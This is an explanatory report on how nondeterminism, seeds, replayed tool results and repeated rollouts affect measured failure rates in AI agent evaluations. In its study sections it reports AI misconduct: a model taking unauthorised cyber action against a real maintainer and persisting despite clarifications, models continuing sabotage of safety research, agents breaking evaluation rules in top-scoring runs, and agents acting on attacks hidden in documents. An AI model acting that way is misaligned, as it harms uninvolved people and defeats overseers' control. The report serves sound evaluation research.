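The small numerical differences that can make two greedy rollouts diverge come from rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Language models add up long lists of numbers at every step, so the order can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

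The order of addition usually varies because the batch size varies. With few requests in a batch, the software may split each long sum into more pieces to keep all of the graphics processor's cores busy, which changes the order. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same traffic, but a single user cannot control the traffic and sees the output vary for no apparent reason. Another common explanation is that the processor adds its parallel cores' results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejected this explanation for language models in its September 2025 analysis. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

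Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in 8.

The split of 992 to 8 in those 1,000 answers reflects how often the server's traffic changed the outcome of a close decision. It should not be read as the model giving "Queens" a probability of 99.2%. An unsafe action with a probability of 0.1 would not normally appear, however often the evaluator repeated the greedy run.

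The variation can still affect safety results. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across repeats at temperature zero, although inconsistent judging caused some of those changes. To isolate the effect of batching, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) ran the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions. In three small models, automated scores changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

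A larger test on 15 models found that batching does not generally affect safety answers more than other answers. The share of answers that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and more answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Batching is thus a small source of error in most evaluations, but it could matter to a claim that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. Kadadekar recommends testing with the same batch settings as the deployed system.

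### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Batch-invariant inference adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. To add 1,000 entries, ordinary software might divide them evenly among the cores it is using, such as four groups of 250. The invariant version always uses groups of 256, which leaves a last group of 232. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 cases in which a label had seemed to change, 22 changed again under standard vLLM and none did in vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

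vLLM and SGLang both offer such a mode, and both leave it off by default. Neither works equally well for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the exact scores that a model gave to every possible next token when the software processed the same text in different ways, such as in a larger batch or with part of it already in a prompt cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, it matched in 209 or 447, depending on which routine handled the attention step. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the scores need not change the chosen token, but a report that only mentions "deterministic mode" does not establish that repeated runs would match. Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, that passed every comparison on seven models.

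Numerical precision also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) says that evaluators often neglect it. The paper's method stores a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits to reduce rounding errors.

Batch invariance slows the model down. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that took 26 seconds under standard vLLM took 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for two of SGLang's attention routines and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch onto the slower routines, which cut the server's throughput by 56%.

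With a fixed amount of computer time, a 34% slowdown reduces 500 rollouts to about 372 and raises the standard error by 16%. The slowdown isn't worth accepting if the aim is only to estimate a failure rate, since small numerical differences will also occur in ordinary use. It can be worthwhile when someone needs to reproduce a particular failure and study it.

Batch invariance does not require zero temperature. An evaluator can sample at the temperature that users will have, give each rollout its own seed and record all the seeds. The rollouts are then independent draws, yet anyone with the same hardware, software version and tool results can regenerate any one of them. However, a deterministic mode makes a forgotten seed much more harmful. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the mode uses seed 42 for any request without one. In its example, a request for a joke at temperature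 0.8 returns the same joke every time.

The table shows what happens to five rollouts of one scenario at a temperature above zero, assuming that the tools return the same results.

| Set-up | Five rollouts in one session | Five restarts, one rollout each |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with default settings | New random numbers each time | Same random numbers at the start, so outputs may repeat |
| vLLM in batch-invariant mode, seed 42 in every request | Copies | Copies |
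| SGLang in deterministic mode, no seed in the requests | Copies | Copies |
| SGLang in deterministic mode, new seeds for each rollout | Independent | Independent |

The entries for the deterministic modes apply to models on which those modes work fully.

### Which randomness did the seed control?

"We ran three seeds" can describe very different experiments. Xu and colleagues tested four models on eight routes with seeds 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 96 episodes. Their seed controlled the environment, including which pedestrians and other moving objects appeared, but did not affect the models' sampling settings. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.9 collisions per episode (standard deviation 2.2 across the three seeds), and a DeepSeek model averaged 55.1 (standard deviation 19.3).

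Those standard deviations combine several sources of variation. The streets changed with every seed, the models presumably sampled new answers in every episode, and their response times varied, which affected where the pedestrians were when the robot acted. The figures therefore don't show how much each model's behaviour varies in the same situation. To measure that for the DeepSeek model on one street, an evaluator would have to keep the environment's seed fixed and run the model several times.

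How a harness computes its seeds can matter too. For the moving objects, Xu and colleagues added the seed to the task's index number, so task 23 with seed 1 and task 24 with seed 0 both use the number 24. If the index numbers match the published route numbers, the 24 combinations of route and seed use only 21 different numbers. This overlap may have little effect because the routes differ, but a formula that mixes the two numbers more thoroughly avoids it. The benchmark already uses such a formula for the vehicles that appear after a traffic violation.

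Larsen's seeds controlled the model's sampling while the prompts stayed the same, and Kadadekar deliberately varied the batch at temperature zero.

| | Environment or prompt | Model's sampling | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | New environment for each seed | Not controlled by the seed | Left to the provider |
| Larsen | Fixed prompts | Five seeds at each of four temperatures | Not varied deliberately |
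| Kadadekar | Fixed prompts | Greedy | Varied deliberately |

ns-3's manual asks researchers to publish their seeds, the generator they used and the way they made their runs independent. A report on a language agent also needs to give the temperature and say which of the model, the simulated user and the environment drew new random numbers in each rollout. "Three environment seeds, five independent rollouts of the model on each, temperature 1" is enough for a reader to see that 15 rollouts of a scenario cover only three versions of its environment.

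## Recorded tool results and replayed transcripts

Besides fixing the random numbers, a harness can put the agent in an environment that always reacts the same way, answer its tool calls from a recording, or start it partway through an earlier rollout. People call several of these practices "replay", but the practices estimate different things.

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, but the agent still samples its actions freely. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten deterministic websites modelled on real shops, productivity tools and similar sites. Five rollouts of a task are five independent observations of the agent, and the share that fail estimates the failure rate in that version of the environment.

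An agent's failure rate in a fixed test environment may differ from its rate in use, where the environment varies. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time when its search tool works and 50% of the time when the search times out. If one live search in ten times out, the failure rate in use is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. A test environment in which the search always works gives a rate of 2%, and extra rollouts only estimate that rate more precisely.

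With recorded tool results, the agent samples freely, but the harness answers its tool calls from a file saved during an earlier rollout. This helps when the real tools are slow, expensive or dangerous. Repeated runs estimate the failure rate given those recorded results. If a recorded mailbox search returned a message full of customers' names, every rollout that makes the same search gets that message, even if most live searches would not return one.

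A full replay of a transcript takes both the model's text and the tool results from the recording, so it adds no new observation of the agent.

Resampling from a saved point restores an earlier rollout to that point and lets the agent continue with newly sampled text. The share of these continuations that fail estimates the agent's failure rate given that history.

| Practice | Model's text | Tool results | What repeated runs estimate |
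|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic environment | New | Follow from the agent's actions by fixed rules | Failure rate in that version of the environment |
| Recorded tool results | New | Recorded | Failure rate given those results |
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | Nothing new about the agent |
| Resampling from a saved point | Recorded up to that point, then new | Recorded up to that point, then live or simulated | Failure rate given that history |

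### When the agent asks for something that nobody recorded

An agent that samples freely will eventually make a request that is not in the recording, such as searching for "Q1 sales" when the recorded rollout searched for "March sales". Khatchadourian (2026) notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a list of recorded responses is therefore not enough, and that an experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

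The rule can greatly change the result. The earlier agent opens the summary folder or the customer folder with equal probability. It leaks in 40% of the runs where it opens the customer folder and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 20%. The table shows the rate an evaluator would measure on average with a recording of only one folder.

| What the harness does with an unrecorded request | Only the customer folder recorded | Only the summary recorded |
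|---|---|---|
| Discards the rollout | 40% | 0% |
| Stops the rollout and counts it as clean | 20% | 0% |
| Returns the recorded folder anyway | 40% | 0% |
| Calls the real tool | 20% | 20% |

In one case, stopping the rollout when it departs from the recording gives the right answer, but only because the unrecorded path happens to be harmless. Discarding rollouts that depart from the recording keeps only those that resemble it, so a recording of a safe rollout tends to produce safe results.

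The harness could also return an error message and let the agent continue. The agent may then give up, or it may try a riskier route that a working tool would have made unnecessary. Alternatively, a language model could write a plausible reply. This keeps the rollout going, but the estimate then depends on how well the simulator imitates the tool and whether the agent notices that the reply is simulated.

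Longer rollouts are more likely to include a call that doesn't match the recording. If each call has a 90% chance of matching, only 35% of ten-call rollouts will match throughout. Evaluators who use recorded results should report the share of rollouts with at least one unmatched call and the rule for handling those calls.

A recorded tool result can be wrong even for a matching request if the agent has changed the environment. Suppose an agent deletes a file and then lists the folder. A recording made before the deletion still shows the file, so the agent may conclude that the deletion failed and try a more drastic command. A simulated environment that tracks the agent's changes avoids this, but the harness must undo those changes between rollouts, as Khatchadourian recommends.

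### What a saved point leaves out

Suppose 5% of an agent's rollouts reach a state where it holds an administrator's password, and 40% of continuations from there end in misuse. This route adds 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If 1% of the rollouts that never reach this state fail in other ways, the overall rate is 2% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.95%.

An evaluator who only resamples from the saved point could estimate the 40% but not the 2%. The same limitation applies to safety certificates built from prepared states.

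The gap also matters when comparing models. When UK AISI tested whether models sabotage AI safety research, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. That would double the harm from this route only if both models reached such situations equally often.

Resampling avoids repeating the early steps, but it cannot make up for too few full rollouts. Suppose 10 of 200 full rollouts reach the password state and 40 of 100 continuations from that state fail. The estimated contribution to the failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points. Drawing 10,000 continuations would only reduce the standard error to about 0.62 points, since most of the uncertainty is about how often agents reach the state.

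The calculation also treats the ten rollouts that reached the state as interchangeable. They may have different histories, which affect what the agent does next. If half of those histories lead to misuse 70% of the time and the other half 10%, the average is 40%, but an evaluator who saves just one of them will measure about 70% or about 10%. Instead of drawing 100 continuations from one history, the evaluator can avoid this error by drawing ten from each of the ten.

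A comparison of transcripts also explains less when the runs share a state but not a history. Chung and colleagues took successful and failed runs of the same task and found the last website state that they shared. Because the websites are deterministic, any difference after that state comes from the agents' actions. The first wrong step was often to open the wrong item's page. But two runs can reach the same page after reading different things, so the failing agent may already have been more likely to fail when it got there. Resampling from just before and just after the wrong step would show how much that step changed the chance of failure. If 30% of continuations from before the step fail and 90% of those from after it fail, the step raised the failure rate by 60 percentage points.

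A saved point must include the state of the environment as well as the text. If the agent created an account earlier in the transcript but the restored server has no such account, the continuations start from a situation that never existed.

### Does a result have to repeat exactly to be checkable?

The argument for fixing the seeds, the temperature and the tool results is that safety results must be checkable, because outsiders rely on them and the companies that produce them benefit from favorable ones. According to this argument, people can check a result only if repeating the evaluation gives them identical transcripts.

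Safety results must be checkable, but checking an estimated failure rate does not require identical transcripts. Suppose a team sees 20 failures in 100 independent rollouts, which gives an interval from about 12% to 28%. Another team draws 100 new rollouts under the same settings and sees 26 failures. None of the transcripts match, but the estimates differ by only 6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 5.9 points, so chance easily explains it. If the second team had seen 45 failures, the gap would be about four standard errors, and the teams would have to look for a difference in their set-ups.

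Repeating the evaluation with everything fixed cannot provide this check, because the other team would also count 20 failures in 100 whether the true rate was 13% or 27%.

When another team checks a result with new rollouts, its estimate has its own sampling error. Even if the team repeats the evaluation exactly, with the same sample size, its estimate will fall inside the original 95% interval only about 83% of the time. The teams should compare the difference between the two estimates with its standard error, as above, instead of treating every estimate outside the interval as a failed replication.

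Other researchers need the original team's logs to check whether it ran what it reported and scored it correctly, because new rollouts cannot show either. They can read the transcripts, reapply the scoring rule and count the failures without running the model. They can also regenerate individual rollouts if the software is batch-invariant and the seeds were recorded.

So the argument supports keeping complete records and describing the settings precisely. It does not support making all the rollouts alike.

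### Where fixed conditions are useful

Financial firms have good reason to want repeatable agents, because they need to know which decisions change when an engineer changes a prompt or a tool. Khatchadourian built a replay harness for this purpose and applied it to 2,957 recorded runs on two invented tasks, handling compliance alerts and repairing faulty data. Khatchadourian uses "replay" for any repeated run compared with stored records, so a replay in this sense can contain newly sampled text.

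The harness separates live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so variation may come from the agent or from changed data. A controlled replay uses a frozen environment or a defined policy for tool responses, which rules out changed data and makes the agent's part in the variation easier to see.

Khatchadourian also compares several parts of each record, because agreement on one can hide differences in another. In one case involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. Under a safety rule that requires escalation, one run would pass and the other two would fail, though a comparison of final decisions would show perfect agreement.

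The harness can also create agreement. When it could not find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it filled in the last option on the task's list, so several unreadable answers would look like one consistent decision. A model that never called a tool scored 100% for repeating its tool use because all of its lists of calls were empty.

The logs had flaws that would hamper an audit. They recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests omitted it and so used the provider's default. The software had also rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs for cases in which the decision changed between runs, which were the cases an auditor would most want to examine. Khatchadourian now recommends recording the settings actually sent and giving each attempt its own identifier, so that a successful retry does not hide an earlier failure.

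There is a strong case that the harness is repeatable, but this does not justify counting the same record twice. A later study of the harness uses some of the same runs, and Khatchadourian states that "shared records are not independent replications".

How much an evaluator can sensibly fix depends on the task. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, define three replay classes:

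| Class | Typical task | What the replay preserves |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Short browser exercises | Summaries or statistics |
| R1 | Longer web tasks | The recorded sequence of events and a frozen evaluator |
| R2 | Repairs to software | The code, the environment's image and the program that checks the repair |

Zhong and colleagues reject using one layer to make every task deterministic. In a repair task, for example, restoring the code and the checker gives every agent the same starting point but still lets it write a new repair each time. The suite stores the version of each component with the result, so later users can tell whether two results come from the same conditions.

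Results from the suite also suggest that testing only under controlled conditions can mislead. Zhong and colleagues compared control programs for web tasks in a clean baseline, based on a replay-oriented benchmark, and in a live setting under moderate stress. The ranking of the programs reversed in all 12 comparable combinations of serving software, seed and budget. Replay alone may not explain the reversal, because the live setting added stress as well as ordinary variation. Still, testing only in the clean baseline would have led to choosing the wrong program for the live setting.

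*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues for determinism in the environments where agents work. Websites shuffle search results, personalise prices and respond at unpredictable speeds. People cope with this, but an agent on a task with many steps may not. If each step succeeds independently with probability δ, the agent completes k steps with probability δᵏ. For a purchase with six steps, that is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8. The formula leaves out retries, which would help an agent recover from failed steps.

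This is an argument for building more dependable services, and it doesn't require changing the agent's own sampling. Ding and Wang also separate correctness from consistency, so δ is zero for an environment that gives the same wrong answer every time but can be high for one whose answers vary, if they are correct. Their proposal would therefore not justify testing an agent on a frozen copy of a website and applying the result to the live one. If the services became stable, however, a deterministic test environment would match real use more closely.

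### UK AISI's replays of a real incident

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software maintainer unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took some unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%). In October, UK AISI described its follow-up study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives the study's design and results.

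In long tasks, the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary to save space. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary just before a key step against the maintainer, then resampled by having models continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access wrote the tool results, drawing on the original transcript where it could, so the continuations could not harm anyone.

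The researchers varied the number of clarifications in the summary, which were edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They kept the task and the rest of the summary fixed. They tested nine levels, from 0 to 16 in steps of two, and drew 25 continuations at each level, for a total of 225 per model and 2,250 across ten models.

Models continued the harmful course in 42% of these continuations, counting attempts and preparations as well as completed actions. This figure is an equally weighted average over ten models and nine levels of clarification, so it depends on which models and levels the researchers chose. The technical report gives most of the rates for individual models only in charts.

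With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 samples. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Even these small samples show a large effect. An exact binomial calculation gives a true rate of at least 89% for 25 out of 25, and a 95% interval from about 3% to 31% for 3 out of 25. Differences between neighbouring levels would be harder to establish, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 points with 25 samples.

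The saved point also allowed a cleaner comparison than separate rollouts could. From the same summary, the researchers either let the model resume its work or asked it about the situation. After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour when it resumed the task did not change. Both continuations had the same history, so missing information cannot explain the difference.

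None of these figures estimates how often Mythos 5 would cause such an incident from a fresh start. The saved history came from a single run. If that was the only one of the 43 runs to reach this point, the rate of reaching it could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 12%. Even if every continuation from this point led to an incident, the rate at which fresh runs cause one this way would be just as uncertain.

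The researchers also made the summary that the continuations started from more accurate, replacing words such as "persona" that the original had used for real people. They did this before adding any clarifications, so the rate with no clarifications is not quite the probability that the original run would have gone the same way again.

Simulated tool results raise a further doubt, since a model that recognises them may behave differently. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis for this reason. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of its trajectories.

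Reviewers can still check the original runs without these simulations. UK AISI gave some researchers at Anthropic access to the unredacted transcripts, and Anthropic published its own analysis. It is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for another review.

To find out whether the behaviour extended beyond one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran an evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of 500 rollouts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. The scenarios cover far more situations than a single saved history, but every rollout began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The 60% rate therefore applies only to agents that are already stuck, not to those that solve the challenge quickly.

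## How much agents vary from run to run

How much copied rollouts mislead an evaluator depends on how much the agent's behaviour varies within a scenario. Measuring this variation takes many independent rollouts of each scenario. Most of the detailed experiments that did this measured skill, though several benchmarks from 2026 ran safety tests more than once.

### Ten runs of a coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in a real program and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and run its loop) and tested each combination at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations on the full set ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in total.

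Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. The model DeepSWE-preview, running in the team's own scaffold at temperature 1.0, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who tested it twice without changing anything could have seen a gain of more than three points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points requires about nine runs of each agent, and a gain of one point requires about 36.

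The spread between runs persisted at temperature zero, where rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can still make two runs differ. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, but its standard deviation was 1.0 point at both temperatures. Devstral-2's average barely changed, from 63.5% at a temperature of 0.2 to 63.8% at zero. Choosing temperature zero for repeatability can therefore shift the score while leaving the noise about the same.

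These figures describe coding skill, and unsafe acts could vary more or less.

### Tasks that an agent sometimes solves

Two measures distinguish consistent success from luck. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

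Researchers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. With m runs of a task, of which c succeeded, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Suppose an agent solved a task in six of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten. Only four runs failed, so every choice of five includes a success and pass@5 is 100%. Six of the 252 choices contain only successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. The same formulas work if we count unsafe outcomes instead of successes, and pass@k is then the probability of at least one unsafe outcome in k runs.

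In the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. So it failed all five attempts on about 47% of the tasks and had mixed results on another 37%.

DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 fall between those of two imaginary agents with the same 34.4% average. The first has a 34.4% chance of success on each task, so its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The second always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, so both figures would be 34.4% and repeating the test would add nothing. DeepSWE-preview consistently solves or fails many tasks, but its results on more than a third vary between runs, and a single run can't identify which tasks those are. Devstral-2 in the team's own scaffold was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but it still had mixed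 results on 27% of tasks.

### How an early difference grows

Setting the temperature to zero only delayed the point where DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged, from a median of the fifth token to the 56th. A different word that early often matters little, because the model may still take the same action next. The difference grows once it changes a tool call, as in the Django example, because all later steps build on what the tool returned.

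*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes the same cascade in security work, where an agent can write a secure program in one run and a vulnerable one in the next. Rollouts can also diverge and still reach the same result, since there are often several ways to complete a task or avoid harm. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks, but their experiment did not vary task length. However long the rollout, a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25.

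*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls agents made from run to run. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 rollouts. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs of the same task had to start with the model.

One score measured how similar the sequences of tools used in two runs were. If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and sends an email, while another skips the lookup, they differ by one edit in three steps, so the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.87. Agreement on the arguments of the calls, such as search terms, dates and recipients, averaged only 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

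Variation in tool choice was associated with mistakes. In the half of the results with steadier tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Differences in arguments did not predict mistakes, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That is reasonable when "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but it is a poor guide for safety tests, because an agent uses the same tool to send a customer file to a colleague or to an outsider, and the two calls may differ in a single argument.

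The study also found that 60% of first differences between runs arose in the first two steps, and it proposes monitoring those steps. The 60% figure is weaker evidence of early divergence than it appears, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so most runs had few later steps where they could diverge.

### Fifty-two runs of one job

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, but a company often cares about only one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that no agent had seen, by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Their 584 runs include 52 under fixed settings for each of six pairings of a scaffold and a model.

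The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing of model and scaffold was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When the researchers took three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimated that telling such scaffolds apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Moving to a larger model brought a clear average gain of 0.0091, but comparing a single run of each model would still favour the smaller one 28% of the time. The models ran on hosted services, so changes by the provider may explain some of this variation.

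The experiment also recorded rule-breaking, which is closer to a safety outcome. The rules barred agents from training on the labelled evaluation data and from computing features from the batch of flights being scored. Ten of the 312 runs broke one of these rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about whether the violations were intentional. A developer who picks the best-scoring run therefore risks selecting one that broke the rules.

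Two pairings had no violations in 52 runs, and one had five. At that rate, three independent runs would have a 74% chance of showing no violations. An evaluator who ran the worst pairing three times would therefore usually conclude that it followed the rules.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Larsen measured safety directly, though in chat models without tools. Four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

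Those percentages mix the effects of the seed, the temperature and the judge. Holding the temperature fixed isolates the seed, apart from the judge's errors and small numerical differences:

| Model | Prompts that changed label across five seeds, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
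| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

At temperature 1.0, changing the seed alone accounts for most of the total. The last column is higher partly because of temperature and partly because a set of 20 answers is more likely to include a disagreement than a set of five.

To find how many label changes came from the judge, Larsen looked at prompts for which a model gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero, since any change of label there must come from the judge. The label changed for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero were judging errors. A second judge also labelled the answers of two models. For those models, counting only answers on which both judges agreed reduced the share of prompts with label changes from 26.8% to 17.5%. That reduction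 is not an estimate of judge error, because the filter also removes borderline answers that really did vary.

An evaluation that labels answers only as safe or unsafe would also show less instability than one that sorts the same answers into three categories. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme. This falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

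Much of the instability came from requests whose harm is debatable. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Labels changed most often at temperature 1.0, but full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may simply have produced less coherent answers.

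These results do not establish whether agents would vary more or less. Agents may vary more because a refusal to a single message involves no tool results and gives an early difference little chance to affect what follows. But larger models may be more consistent than the small ones in this test.

### Stable averages over unstable scenarios

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little variation in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which tests agents on 258 scenarios that combine images with simulated phone apps. They repeated the entire benchmark three times for two models, with a fresh environment and simulated user each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change. Rescoring the same recordings three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the judge may account for much of even this small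 spread.

This is good evidence that one run is enough to rank models that are far apart. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 48.8% of scenarios and GLM 4.6V in 19.0%, a gap that a deviation of one point cannot explain. It is much weaker evidence about individual scenarios, because chance errors in different scenarios partly cancel in the average. GPT-5.4 succeeded 41.5% of the time. Even if it had that chance in every scenario, so that no result was predictable, the standard deviation of the average would be only √(0.415 × 0.585/258), or 3.1 points. A deviation of one point would result if the model had an even chance of success in about 27 scenarios and its results in the other 231 never varied.

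A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is also imprecise. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 1.21 points is about 0.6 to 7.6 points.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports both levels. Its developers ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times and got an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test situations, 15 passed an automated check every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The developers chose this model because they expected it to be unsteady, so the share may be lower for stronger ones. Five repeats give comparable figures for some of the other experiments:

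| Experiment | Standard deviation of the average | Share with mixed results in five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens, GLM-5.1 | 0.9 points | 50% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 1.5 points | 37% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 in the team's scaffold | 1.1 points | 27% |
| Larsen, four models at temperature 1.0 | Not reported | 13% to 24% |

An agent's score on a single scenario can vary widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which the paper interprets as a consistent failure. A response cache would also produce identical scores, so that interpretation depends on each run having generated new responses.

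Safety evaluations need to compare the size of the deviation with the failure rate. A deviation of one percentage point is small relative to a success rate of 41.5%. But if an agent fails in 1% of rollouts, chance could give the average over 258 scenarios a standard deviation of up to 0.6 points, more than half the failure rate. One run could then show no failures and the next a failure rate of nearly 2%, even though the deviation looks small in percentage points.

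### Single and repeated runs in safety benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks still run each scenario once. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of scaffold and model on 328 scenarios that hide an attack in something the agent encounters, such as a document, a webpage or a stored memory. Each combination ran each scenario once, and 68.0% of the 6,560 rollouts were unsafe. The paper's intervals come from resampling the 76 office tasks behind the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues note that these intervals do not cover variation across repeated runs.

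This variation has little effect on the overall result. With 6,560 independent rollouts, chance within scenarios adds a standard error of at most about 0.6 points to the 68.0%. Comparisons between configurations are less reliable. Among rollouts in which the agent demonstrably met the attack or defended against it, Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 58.0% with the OpenClaw scaffold and 63.9% with Codex. Each rate comes from roughly 300 rollouts, so chance could give the difference a standard error of up to 4 points. The 5.9-point gap could therefore disappear in a second run, but the much larger gap between the safest combination and the least safe one, which had an unsafe rate of 93.7%, would not.

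Which scenarios are dangerous for a given combination is the least certain of all, because each had only one rollout.

Other benchmarks from 2026 do repeat their scenarios. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) paired each of 212 risky coding scenarios with a harmless twin, to distinguish agents that avoid harm from agents that cannot do the work. They tested 51 model-scaffold combinations. The 86,496 rollouts work out to four per scenario and four per twin for each combination. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0% of the twins but still caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky scenarios.

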